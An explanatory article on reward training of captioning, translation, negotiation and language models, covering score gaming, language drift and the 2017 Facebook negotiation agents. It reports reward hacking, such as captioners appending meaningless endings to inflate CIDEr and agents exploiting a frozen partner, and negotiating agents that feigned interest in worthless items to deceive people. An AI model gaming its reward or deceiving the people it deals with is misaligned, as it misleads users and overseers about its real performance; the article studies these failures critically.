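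They then deleted the bad endings and rescored the captions, and the main model's CIDEr fell from 105.7 to 100.8. The supervised model had scored 95.1, so nearly half of the apparent gain from reward training came from the meaningless words at the end.

To fix this, they limited the words the model could choose during reward training. They collected every four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the human training captions. At each step, the model could pick only a word that completed one of these sequences, which cut its options from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. People do not end captions with "with a", so the model could no longer learn to do so. In a second version, a small neural language model trained on the same captions ruled out improbable words instead.

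| Captioner | CIDEr | CIDEr without bad endings | Share of bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.1 | 95.1 | 0% |
| Self-critical | 105.7 | 100.8 | 43.7% |
| With four-word constraint | 102.0 | 102.0 | 0% |
| With language-model constraint | 105.9 | 105.9 | 0% |

Volunteers compared the four-word version with the unconstrained model on 200 images. They preferred the constrained caption in 400 judgments and the unconstrained one in 251, and saw no clear difference in 349. The constrained model also produced more new captions, with 77.8% absent from the training data, compared with 59.3% for the unconstrained model. Guo and colleagues had also changed the training to sample ten captions per image and learn only from the best, so the constraint may not explain all of these results.

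The language-model version matched the unconstrained model's CIDEr without any bad endings, so broken captions were an easy way to score high on these images but not the only way. On the online test, the unconstrained model still led 109.3 to 104.3, though its bad endings helped raise its score.

### Reward-trained captions that people preferred

Reward training did not always make captions worse. Liu and colleagues trained one captioner on SPIDEr, a score that combines SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. Each score partly offsets the other's weaknesses, since a caption that repeats "on the street" for 30 words gains nothing on SPICE and matches few of the references' longer phrases on CIDEr. They trained a second captioner on a weighted mixture of the standard scores BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and METEOR. Neither captioner received further imitation training after reward training began.

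Three raters judged each model's caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided. They rated 38% of the supervised model's captions okay or better. Both reward-trained models did significantly better. The SPIDEr model beat the one trained on the standard mixture by 4 percentage points, although it scored lower on every standard measure. Raters judged 87% of a sample of captions written by people okay or better.

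This is good evidence that a reward can make captions more accurate, but weaker evidence about fluency. Liu and colleagues say they told raters to consider both, but the definitions of the four grades mention only whether the caption describes the picture correctly and specifically. A caption with the right objects and a clumsy ending could have received a good grade, but the examples they printed from both models are ordinary grammatical sentences. The raters did not see captions from a model trained on CIDEr alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from combining scores.

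### BLEU gains that readers did not notice

In translation, the reward was usually BLEU or something close to it, and the effects were smaller. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) applied reinforcement learning to a production-scale system. BLEU works poorly on single sentences because it was designed for whole test sets, so the paper used a variant called GLEU, which is the smaller of precision and recall over sequences of one to four tokens. Padding a translation lowers its precision unless the added text is mostly correct, so padding offers little benefit once the translation is about as long as the reference.

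The engineers also kept imitation in the training objective, with a weight of 0.017 against 1 for the reward. After this training, BLEU for single models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English-to-French translation but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on English-to-German.

For the human evaluation, they combined eight English-to-French models of each kind and asked bilingual raters to score 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect in meaning and grammar).

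| English-to-French translations | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The BLEU gain did not appear in the ratings. The engineers suggested that the sample was too small, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU was too slight for raters to notice, or that BLEU did not match what readers value. The first two are plausible. Moving from the older system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 to the human score, and at that rate another 0.81 BLEU would add only about 0.14. But the ratings did not rise even that much, and Google left reward training out of its later experiments on production data. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, concluded that reinforcement learning had difficulty improving on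 the stronger systems that followed.

BLEU can also fall when translations improve in some respects. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compared training on BLEU with training on BLEURT, a score from a neural network trained to predict human ratings. On German-to-English translation, training on BLEURT lowered BLEU from 30.21 to 28.94, while training on BLEU raised it to 30.98. Human judges found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the source's meaning, but their judgments of overall adequacy were less consistent across languages.

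### What reward training changes in a translator

To explain such modest results, Choshen and colleagues argued that reward training mostly reinforces the few tokens a model already favors. This concentrates the model's probability on those tokens, which may be enough to raise BLEU whatever the reward is. Their main evidence was that a constant reward raised BLEU almost exactly as much as a real one.

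They also looked at where the correct token ranked when the supervised model did not put it first. In about half of these cases it ranked fourth or lower, and their simulations had shown that tokens ranked that low hardly move. The trained system's results were consistent with this, as more correct tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with no consistent change in the rest of the top ten. They argued that if reward training only reorders the leading candidates, developers could get the same benefit more easily by generating several translations and reranking them.

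Subtracting a baseline from the reward should only reduce noise. But in Choshen and colleagues' system, doing this so that the reward averaged zero stopped the model from learning at all. They took this as another sign that differences in reward had not caused the improvement.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied with experiments that distinguished sharpening from improvement. They took a German-to-English model trained on one collection of texts and adapted it to a set of transcribed talks. The table shows how much each method raised the average probability of the model's most likely token, and the resulting BLEU score.

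| Training on the new texts | Rise in top token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 95% | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 104% | 27.08 |
| Supervised training | 25% | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the model most and improved it least, while supervised training did the opposite. Sharpening is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a higher BLEU score. Subtracting the average reward added almost 2 points here, although it had stopped learning in Choshen and colleagues' system. BLEU is never negative, but subtracting the average makes below-average rewards negative. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the gain to these negative rewards, which let training push the model away from bad translations.

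Minimum risk training, the most successful of the reward methods, samples several translations of a sentence and moves probability from the worse ones to the better ones. Choshen and colleagues had proved that the usual form of this method does not maximize the expected reward and can converge to other parameter values, but the method still gained 6.7 BLEU.

The reply clearly shows that the reward matters when models move to new kinds of text. Its evidence is weaker for text like the training data, where Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gains were at most about half a BLEU point. Their constant reward gained practically nothing there, whereas Choshen and colleagues' had gained 0.41. The two groups used different systems and settings, and neither explains the discrepancy. Both measured translation quality only with BLEU, so their experiments do not show whether the translations became more or less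 natural to read.

The dispute helps explain why translation models escaped the damage seen in captioning models. A reward that changes only the order of the top few candidates can do little to improve or ruin the text. Google's flat human ratings are consistent with this. Guo and colleagues' captioner, by contrast, moved far enough from its supervised starting point to adopt endings the supervised model never produced.

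### BLEU as a reward for large language models

Chang and colleagues trained language models to follow instructions with BLEU as the reward. As a control, much like Choshen and colleagues' constant reward, they also tried giving each answer a random reward between 0 and 1. Random rewards barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average, from 34.3 to 35.3, while BLEU raised it to 44.6. In a 3-billion-parameter model, random rewards lowered the average from 30.1 to 25.8. The gains from BLEU therefore depended on what the reward measured.

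Those gains may not be specific to reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the same examples had reached 40.0 after one pass through the data. When Chang and colleagues ran it for as many update steps as the reward training, it reached 45.8, slightly above the BLEU-trained model's score.

The outputs did not become noticeably repetitive. On a measure of repeated phrases of up to four words, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.5% after BLEU training and 20.1% after the shorter supervised training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly higher after BLEU training, at 18.9% against 17.4%. On all three question sets that Chang and colleagues checked, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers also contained well-supported factual claims more often after BLEU training than after supervised training.

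Besides the stronger starting models, BLEU's formula partly explains the difference. BLEU counts a phrase as matched only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so a loop like the one in the bus caption would add unmatched phrases and lower the score. It also penalizes short outputs, which discourages writing only a few safe words. Chang and colleagues found that neither component alone agreed well with human preferences.

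BLEU still depends heavily on its references. When the same 7-billion-parameter model was trained with answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as references, it averaged only 34.6, about where it had started, compared with 45.3 when it was trained with the dataset's own references. Gemini is a strong model, but its answers averaged 670 tokens, and the model being trained could write at most 512. Length may therefore have accounted for much of the reward.

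The choice of score also still favors some qualities over others. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about recordings, using BLEU, METEOR or one of three versions of ROUGE as the reward. Each reward produced the best result on its own measure, usually with worse results on the others, and BLEU gave the best average.

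Large models can still fail as badly as the early captioning models when a score leaves out something basic. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes models trained to translate into Chinese with two rewards, one of which measured readability regardless of language. The share of a Llama model's output that was not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, and a GPT model judged the translations worse than those it produced before training. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language cut the share to 1.2%.

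## The Deal or No Deal negotiation agents

Captioning and translation models were rewarded for matching text that people had written. A negotiation agent can be rewarded only for the deal it reaches, regardless of the words it uses. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way at Facebook AI Research for *Deal or No Deal?*. They mentioned in one sentence that some agents had drifted away from English, and by the end of that summer newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down robots with a secret language.

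### The game and the supervised agent

Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Some items are worth something to both players, so no division gives both of them 10 points. The players chat in free text until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the division, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, which earns them nothing.

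In one game that Lewis and colleagues printed, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. For the person it played, each book was worth 1 point, and the hats and ball were worth 2 points each. The agent got both hats and scored its full 10 points, while the person got the books and the ball and scored 6.

To teach the agents to negotiate, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to play 5,808 games with each other. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, and 80.1% ended in agreement. A small recurrent network, not previously trained on other text, learned to predict every word of these dialogues from one player's items and values. A second part of the network used the finished dialogue to predict how the players would divide the items.

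This supervised agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. It was trained only to imitate what people tend to say in a negotiation, so its training didn't favor a 9-point deal over a 4-point one.

### One training dialogue

The researchers therefore continued training on the final score. A training dialogue between the learning agent, A, and its partner, B, goes as follows:

1. Both agents receive the same items, and each receives its own values.
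2. A writes a message by drawing one word at a time from its probabilities, until it produces a marker that ends the turn.
3. B reads the message and replies in the same way. They alternate until one of them produces a marker that ends the dialogue.
4. Each agent predicts the agreed division, and A receives its points, or zero if the predictions conflict.
5. REINFORCE adjusts A's parameters to make the words A wrote more likely or less likely. B's words serve only as context.

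The update multiplies the gradient for A's word at position t by

R = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is A's score, μ is the running average of its earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. Suppose the average so far is 6 points and A gets a 10-point deal. The last word has a weight of +4, and a word 20 places earlier has a weight of 4 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.4. If the talks fail, the same two words have weights of −6 and about −2.2.

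Grammar does not affect this calculation, so "hats me" earns as much credit as "I would like the hats" if both lead to the same deal at the same point in the dialogue.

### The drift and the two anchors

Lewis and colleagues tried making B another copy of the agent that learns at the same time, and found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". They report nothing else about the run, including its perplexity, score, sample dialogues or whether it included any supervised training. Lee and colleagues later measured drift in a translation game between two learning agents.

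In the published experiments, B was instead a frozen copy of the supervised agent. Because its parameters never change, B can't adapt to whatever A starts to write. It keeps replying as it learned to reply to human English, and A has to get good deals out of those replies. But B is only a model of how people respond, so if it reacts favorably to something that would annoy a person, A's training will reinforce that too.

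To keep the agent's language close to human language, the researchers also made one supervised update after every four reward updates, using a batch of 16 examples from the human dialogues. The learning rate was 0.5 for the supervised update and 0.1 for the reward updates, and they clipped the gradients of both at 1.0. If the clipping limited the overall length of the gradient, as it did in the earlier supervised stage, four reward updates could together move the parameters by at most 0.4, and the one supervised update by up to 0.5.

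Reward training used 4,086 simulated conversations. If each conversation produced one reward update, the agent would also have received about 1,000 supervised updates, covering about 16,000 human examples. The whole training set had at most about 10,600 examples, counting each dialogue once from each player's side, so the agent would have gone through it about one and a half times during reward training. The researchers report results only for the two anchors together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

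### Better scores against the partner, worse against people

The researchers also tested a planning method they called rollouts. Before each message, the agent samples ten candidates, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the candidate with the highest expected score. Rollouts change which message the agent sends without changing its parameters.

The four agents played against the supervised agent and against human workers. The workers believed they were playing another person, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the agent's average score and the second is its opponent's, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

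| Agent | Against the supervised agent | Against people | Deals closed with people | Agent's score per closed deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reward-trained with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

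The reward-trained agent easily beat the partner it had trained with, but it averaged fewer points than the supervised agent when negotiating with people. It scored slightly more per deal but closed fewer deals. If it had closed as many as the supervised agent while keeping its 6.4 points per deal, it would have averaged about 4.9.

In negotiations with people, Lewis and colleagues' reward-trained agents earned more points per closed deal than their supervised agents. Over all dialogues, however, reward training lowered the average score, from 4.7 to 4.3 without rollouts and from 5.2 to 4.6 with them. Lewis and colleagues describe the reward-trained agents as outperforming the supervised ones, which is true only for closed deals.

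The anchored agent's language changed only a little. Its perplexity on people's messages in the test set rose from 5.47 to 5.86, so the probability it gave to a typical human word fell by about 7%. The researchers caution that this may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. An agent that has learned to hold out for more will give a lower probability to messages in which a person accepts a modest offer.

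Their other measure supports this reading. They had each agent rank 2,083 human messages by how likely it was to send them, and recorded the rank of the message a person had actually sent. Reward training hardly changed the average rank, which went from 521.8 to 517.6. Adding rollouts to the supervised agent worsened it from 521.8 to 844.1, although the network's parameters, and therefore its command of English, were unchanged. An agent can evidently become much less like a person in what it chooses to say without its grammar changing. Later work on the same dialogues tried to separate the two by rewarding only the choice of what to say.

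### Habits that worked on the simulated partner

The agents that were trained to maximize reward, or that planned for it, tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the supervised agent, which tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns for the reward-trained agent with rollouts, compared with 5.3 for the supervised agent, and the reward-trained agent with rollouts closed the fewest deals of any agent.

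The same agent also often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this came from the human dialogues, where a message that begins with "I agree" usually comes near the end and the other player rarely keeps bargaining. A model trained on these dialogues therefore predicts that the partner will accept whatever follows, even new terms that a person would recognize as a counteroffer. The agent used such a model as its training partner and to simulate the rest of the conversation.

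Both habits are grammatical, and freezing the partner model cannot prevent them because the agent uses them to exploit that model. Mixing human dialogues into the training should discourage them somewhat, since people seldom open a counteroffer with "Deal", but it did not eliminate them.

A third habit, asking for worthless items and then conceding them, did work on people. In the game with the two valuable hats, the agent first asked for everything except the ball, including four books that were worth nothing to it. When the person refused, it conceded the books and kept the hats. Lewis and colleagues call this deception and report numerous cases, but they don't give a rate.

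### The transcript and the shutdown story

Facebook announced the research in a blog post on June 14, 2017. The post repeated the sentence about divergence and added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", a description that is not in the paper. Adrienne LaFrance of *The Atlantic* wrote about "a buried line" in the research, and by June 16 the Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) had quoted LaFrance's article.

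LaFrance published the famous transcript on June 20, apparently for the first time in full, in an article that survives as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). The transcript has twelve messages between agents called Bob and Alice. Bob writes lines such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops, and Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", with many more repetitions of "to me".

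The transcript is in neither the paper nor the blog post. LaFrance presented it as a negotiation that Facebook had observed and quoted a spokesperson from the lab about it. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking*, Facebook also gave a sample to the design site of the magazine *Fast Company*, so the text is very probably genuine. But none of these accounts gives the items, their values, the final division or the training settings, so the transcript cannot be matched to a particular run.

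It is less clear whether the messages were a working code. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of an agent repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, but he was not translating the transcript. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interprets "i i can i i i everything else" as a request for three items, with the rest going to the partner, but does not explain how anyone established that meaning.

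The transcript gives little support to this reading. Bob's messages contain one, three or five instances of "i", but Alice's replies do not consistently match the number. After five, she replies once with "balls have a ball" and once with "balls have 0". The count could still have affected the final division. The researchers could have tested this by changing the count and rerunning the last step, but the paper includes no such test. The spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes ended in a deal. That is weak evidence for a code, because two agents that train together could also learn to predict compatible divisions whatever the messages contain.

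Some of the repetition may have come from decoding. The agents in the paper drew their words from sharpened probabilities, which makes loops more likely, and "to me to me to me" looks like one. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman compared the exchange to what Google Translate produces from nonsense input, and thought there was too little information to tell whether it resembled a human language.

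In July, the story became one about a shutdown. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traces the change to a July 14 *Fast Company* article about whether people should stop machines from inventing languages. Two days later, Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* spread the article's account, including the line "Then they stopped it." By July 31, alarmed headlines had appeared in *The Telegraph*, which announced that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented their own language, and *The Sun*, which asked whether machines were taking over.

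Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He explained that in some early experiments the team rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, and over thousands of conversations the agents began to use words in ways that people would not. The team wanted agents that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and changed the training. A Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*.

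The dates support Lewis. The June paper already describes the frozen partner and the supervised updates, so the researchers had dealt with the drift weeks before anyone reported an emergency. They did end some experiments, as the headlines claimed, but they were not alarmed and did not end the project.

The corrections also contained errors. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) rightly dismissed the panic on August 1 but attributed the gibberish to a software bug. According to Lewis, the program followed its reward, which included no incentive to use English. Lewis told Snopes that later experiments rewarded the agents for correct English, but the paper describes no such reward, only imitation of human dialogues.

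Lewis's account suggests a second possible cause of the drift, which the paper doesn't mention. If the early experiments rewarded only the goal, the run with two learning agents may have lacked supervised updates as well as a frozen partner. Facebook also didn't publish the drifted pair's scores, which would be needed to tell whether the agents had developed a better code than English or had merely lost the ability to write English.

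### Large language models playing the same game

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) let both players learn instead of freezing one, as in the 2017 setup that had failed. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and in their main experiments gave it the rules but no human negotiations. They did not penalize the model for moving away from its original version.

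Their method, filtered behavior cloning, is a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. Two copies of the model play 500 games. The program keeps each player's record of a game if that player scored above the round's average, and the model trains on those records by ordinary next-word prediction. The retrained model then plays the next 500 games, for up to ten rounds. The program discards below-average records, whereas REINFORCE would train the model to make those dialogues less likely.

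The researchers also varied the goal. In the original, semi-competitive game, players keep their own points. In a cooperative version, each player receives the sum of both players' points, up to 19.

| Game and partner | Score before | Highest score after self-play | Agreement before | Agreement after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
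| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Unlike the agents of 2017, GPT-3.5 did much better with people after self-play, but it also started from a much lower level. Before self-play, it often invented items, forgot what the items were worth to it, or submitted proposals that did not match what it had just agreed to. Most of the gain came from reaching valid agreements more often. Among semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds of training (correlation −0.04). Self-play apparently taught the model to play the game correctly but not to bargain better.

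People's scores with the model show that its English remained usable, but how it changed depended on the goal. In the semi-competitive game, dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank. In the cooperative game, dialogues became much longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, perhaps because partners with a shared score gain by telling each other everything. Liao and colleagues did not have people rate the messages' fluency, but they used GPT-4 to look for false statements about values, impossible offers and proposals that contradicted the discussion. The share of messages with these faults fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Training on this game therefore does not inevitably produce the deception that appeared in 2017, though many of the faults that disappeared here were probably confusion rather than lying.

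The model did develop a private convention in the strictly competitive version of the game, where each player's reward is its own points minus the other's. Its sentences were still English, but it learned to submit the share its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose the players have agreed that one takes three books and the other takes two hats and a ball. If both submit the other's share, the two proposals still add up to the full pool and the game counts as an agreement. A person who plays normally submits their own share, which the model also submits, so the proposals clash and both players get nothing. In preliminary tests, about 95% of the games with people ended without agreement.

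In the ordinary game, Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on games played by GPT-4 before starting self-play. Two rounds of self-play raised its score with people from 4.2 to 5.8, but a third lowered it to 3.6. In that third round, its score against its own copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so the drop would not have been visible from self-play scores alone.

They offer several explanations for why the language degraded less than in 2017. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and a stronger language model may be less prone to degrading. The number of games doesn't support the first explanation, since ten rounds make 5,000 games, more than the 4,086 conversations in the 2017 training. But the partner changed only ten times, whereas two agents that update after every dialogue can adapt to each other thousands of times. A large model's language can also degrade.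 *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports ungrammatical and sometimes illegible reasoning in recent large models whose reward depends only on the final answer.

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) returned to a frozen partner in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Deal or No Deal and five other negotiation games against an unchanging copy of itself. After each batch of conversations, a second model learned to predict the final outcome from the conversation so far and the agent's next message, and that prediction became the reward for the next stage of training. On new Deal or No Deal scenarios, the average return rose from 0.52 to 0.70. The return is the agent's points divided by 5, reduced by a tenth for every turn after the first, so it rewards speed as well as good terms.

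Imitating the model's own successful conversations, much as in filtered behavior cloning, left the return at 0.50. The Qwen model had less to gain than GPT-3.5 from learning to reach agreements. A deal is worth at most 2 on this scale, so to start with a return of 0.52, it must have reached deals in at least 26% of games, compared with 6.8% for the untrained GPT-3.5.

The trained Qwen model had shorter conversations, revealed its private values less often and made more use of what its partner had disclosed. It also learned to trade items it valued little for those it valued more. GPT-3.5 had not learned these skills through self-play. But every conversation was between two language models, and in 2017 the harm from training against a fixed partner became apparent only in games with people.

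Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that much larger assistants still abandon their position after limited resistance, as the supervised agent did. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards and distillation on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal. It averaged 0.627 on their measure of how well a model serves its user, compared with 0.613 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

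## A translation game that measured drift

Lewis and colleagues saw their negotiating agents drift away from English but could not measure how far, because a negotiation has no correct wording to compare the messages with. Lee and colleagues devised a game in which two networks translate French into German by way of English. Researchers have a correct human translation for every English message, so they can compare the two at any point in training.

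### The rules

The sentences come from Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 photographs, each with the same caption in English, French and German. A round goes as follows:

1. Agent A reads the French caption and samples an English message, one token at a time.
2. Agent B reads the message, without the French, and assigns a probability to the correct German caption.
3. A's reward is the logarithm of that probability, R = log p_B(German | message), and REINFORCE updates A accordingly.
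4. A supervised update makes the correct German more probable the next time B reads a similar message.

B learns from whatever A writes, so it adapts to A's English, good or bad. Lee and colleagues kept the English captions for scoring, so neither agent trains on them during the game.

Both agents start as supervised translators, small recurrent networks trained on transcripts of TED talks. The BLEU score of B's German measures success at the task, and the BLEU score of A's English measures drift. English BLEU starts at only 27.18, probably in part because captions differ from talks, so changes in the score matter more than its absolute value.

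BLEU cannot distinguish a good paraphrase from a mistake, but large drops in BLEU matched human judgments. Lu and colleagues ran their own version of the game and asked 22 people to compare pairs of translations. People preferred the supervised model's English to the drifted English in 75% of comparisons when they could see the French, and in 84% when they saw only the English.

### Messages that did not end

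A's messages became extremely long during training because the reward did not depend on the marker that ends a sentence. B learned from the reference captions where to end its German translations, so extra English words did them little harm.

Long messages also distort the measurement, because each extra word lowers BLEU even if the rest of the sentence is perfect. Lee and colleagues therefore limited each English message to the length of the French caption, so a fall in BLEU had to come from the wording.

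Lu and colleagues ran their version, which does not use REINFORCE, with and without this limit. English BLEU fell from 29.4 to 14.5 without the limit but only to 23.4 with it, while German BLEU was about 27 either way. Excess length thus accounted for about 60% of the apparent damage in their version. But the limit did not repair the grammar. A separate language model's average loss on the English rose from 2.49 before the game to 5.33 without the limit and 5.04 with it.

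### The damage without an anchor

Lee and colleagues' agents drifted far from English even with the limit on length. German BLEU rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

Most of the improvement in German required no drift. When the researchers froze A and trained only B, German BLEU reached 22.37 with the English unchanged. B had learned to write German captions instead of German talks and to cope with A's usual mistakes. Training B alone accounts for about three quarters of the 8.21-point gain.

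Some of the damage was structural drift, the loss of grammar and fluency. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table", with further repetitions. On the Multi30k development captions, distinct tokens made up 87% of an average message before the game and 65% after it.

Across all its messages, though, A used 3,197 distinct tokens, up from 2,867. Its word distribution had also become flatter, because it used common words less often and rare words more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words help B less because they do little to distinguish one caption from another. The training objective may also have contributed, since it included a bonus for spreading probability over more words, which they used to encourage exploration. They did not report a run without the bonus.

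The agents also showed semantic drift, in which words come to mean something different from what they mean to people. The clearest case is the agent that often wrote "punk" for "child". The rules of the game suggest how such a convention could start, regardless of the word's English meaning. A might sample "punk" by chance in a caption about a child. The supervised update then makes B more likely to produce the German for "child" when it reads "punk". The next time A writes "punk" for a child, the reward is a little higher, and REINFORCE makes A more likely to use the word again.

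B's fluent German can hide how much meaning the English has lost. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, A wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". B correctly described a child sitting at a table, but wrote that the child was reading a book. The message mentioned neither a snack nor a book, so B apparently supplied an activity that German captions often mention.

### Rewards for fluency and for matching an image

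Lee and colleagues tried two additions to A's reward. The fluency reward uses a separate language model trained on human English:

R = log p_B(German | message) + β_LM log p_LM(message)

The image reward uses a ranker, a network trained to match captions with photographs:

R = log p_B(German | message) + β_G log p_G(image | message)

The weights β_LM and β_G set the strength of each addition, and the researchers chose them by trying a range of values. With both additions, the reward has three terms. The agents never receive the photographs, which affect A only through the ranker's score. This use of photographs is an example of grounding, which ties the meaning of a message to something outside the text.

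The fluency score covers the whole message. Lee and colleagues also tried scoring each word separately but got worse results. They suspected that the frequent fluency signal had overwhelmed the task reward, which arrives only once per message.

They trained language models on Wikipedia articles, on two collections of photo captions (COCO and Flickr30k), and on all three together. The table gives the average of three runs for each setting.

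| Language model's training text | English BLEU, no image reward | English BLEU, with image reward | German BLEU, no image reward | German BLEU, with image reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fluency reward | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| COCO captions | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

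The fluency reward from the Wikipedia model alone recovered 9.25 of the 14.80 points of English BLEU that the unanchored agents had lost, while the image reward alone recovered 1.82. BLEU may understate the image reward's effect, because a message can name everything in the picture and still score badly if the words are in the wrong order.

All the anchored agents also produced better German than the unanchored ones. The best came within 2.65 points of a network trained to translate French captions directly into German, which scored 30.73.

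### Fluent messages with missing content

The fluency term does not use the French sentence, the German sentence or the picture, so a plausible English sentence gets the same score whether or not it translates the caption. Only B's term rewards the right content, but B can adapt to the wrong words or guess the missing ones.

An invented example shows how a correct word can disappear. Suppose A is choosing between "a man in a black jacket" and "a man in a jacket". If the language model gives "black" a probability of 0.02 and the other words the same probabilities in both messages, including "black" lowers log p_LM by 3.9. Suppose also that B gives the German word for "black" a probability of 0.5 when the English mentions the color and 0.1 when it doesn't. Leaving out "black" then lowers log p_B by 1.6. If β_LM is greater than about 0.41, the shorter message gets a higher reward.

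The image term can reverse this. If leaving out "black" halves the probability that the ranker assigns to the right photograph, log p_G falls by 0.69. With β_LM at 0.5, an image weight above about 0.5 makes the color worth mentioning again.

Lee and colleagues gave a similar example. The agent trained with the fluency reward described the old man in the black jacket as being in "a jacket", and the German translation also lacked the color. The agent trained with both rewards wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

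The fluency reward also favored tokens that are common in the language model's training text, even when they did not belong in a caption. The agents added quotation marks after the final full stop. These are frequent in ordinary prose, so they barely lowered the fluency reward, and B could ignore them. The agents trained for fluency used only 2,438 distinct tokens on the Multi30k development captions, compared with 2,867 for the supervised model.

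To see which kinds of words survived, Lee and colleagues looked at translations of TED talks, the material A had learned from before the game. For each type of word in the human translation, they counted how often A's translation contained the same word.

| Type of word | No anchor | Fluency reward | Fluency and image rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stops | 36% | 84% | 88% |
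| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The fluency reward restored many of the small grammatical words but almost none of the nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives worse. The image reward helped with all four kinds of content word. These figures support the researchers' proposal that one reward protects grammar and the other protects meaning. They omit the supervised model, so it is unclear how many of the missing verbs the game had removed and how many A had never translated correctly.

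### How strong the case for images is

Adding the image reward to the fluency reward raised English BLEU by 2.0 points with the Wikipedia model and by 1.1 to 1.2 points with the other three. Runs with the same settings varied by about as much. For the Wikipedia pair, the standard deviation was 1.25 without the image reward and 1.91 with it. None of the four gains would be convincing alone, but their average is 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the runs were independent, so a real effect is likely.

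Lee and colleagues reported that every gain was statistically significant at a threshold of 0.02. They took the run with the median German score from each setting and compared the two sets of English sentences. The test shows that those particular models differ by more than the choice of test sentences would explain, but not that a new pair of runs would differ in the same way. The second question is more relevant when runs vary this much.

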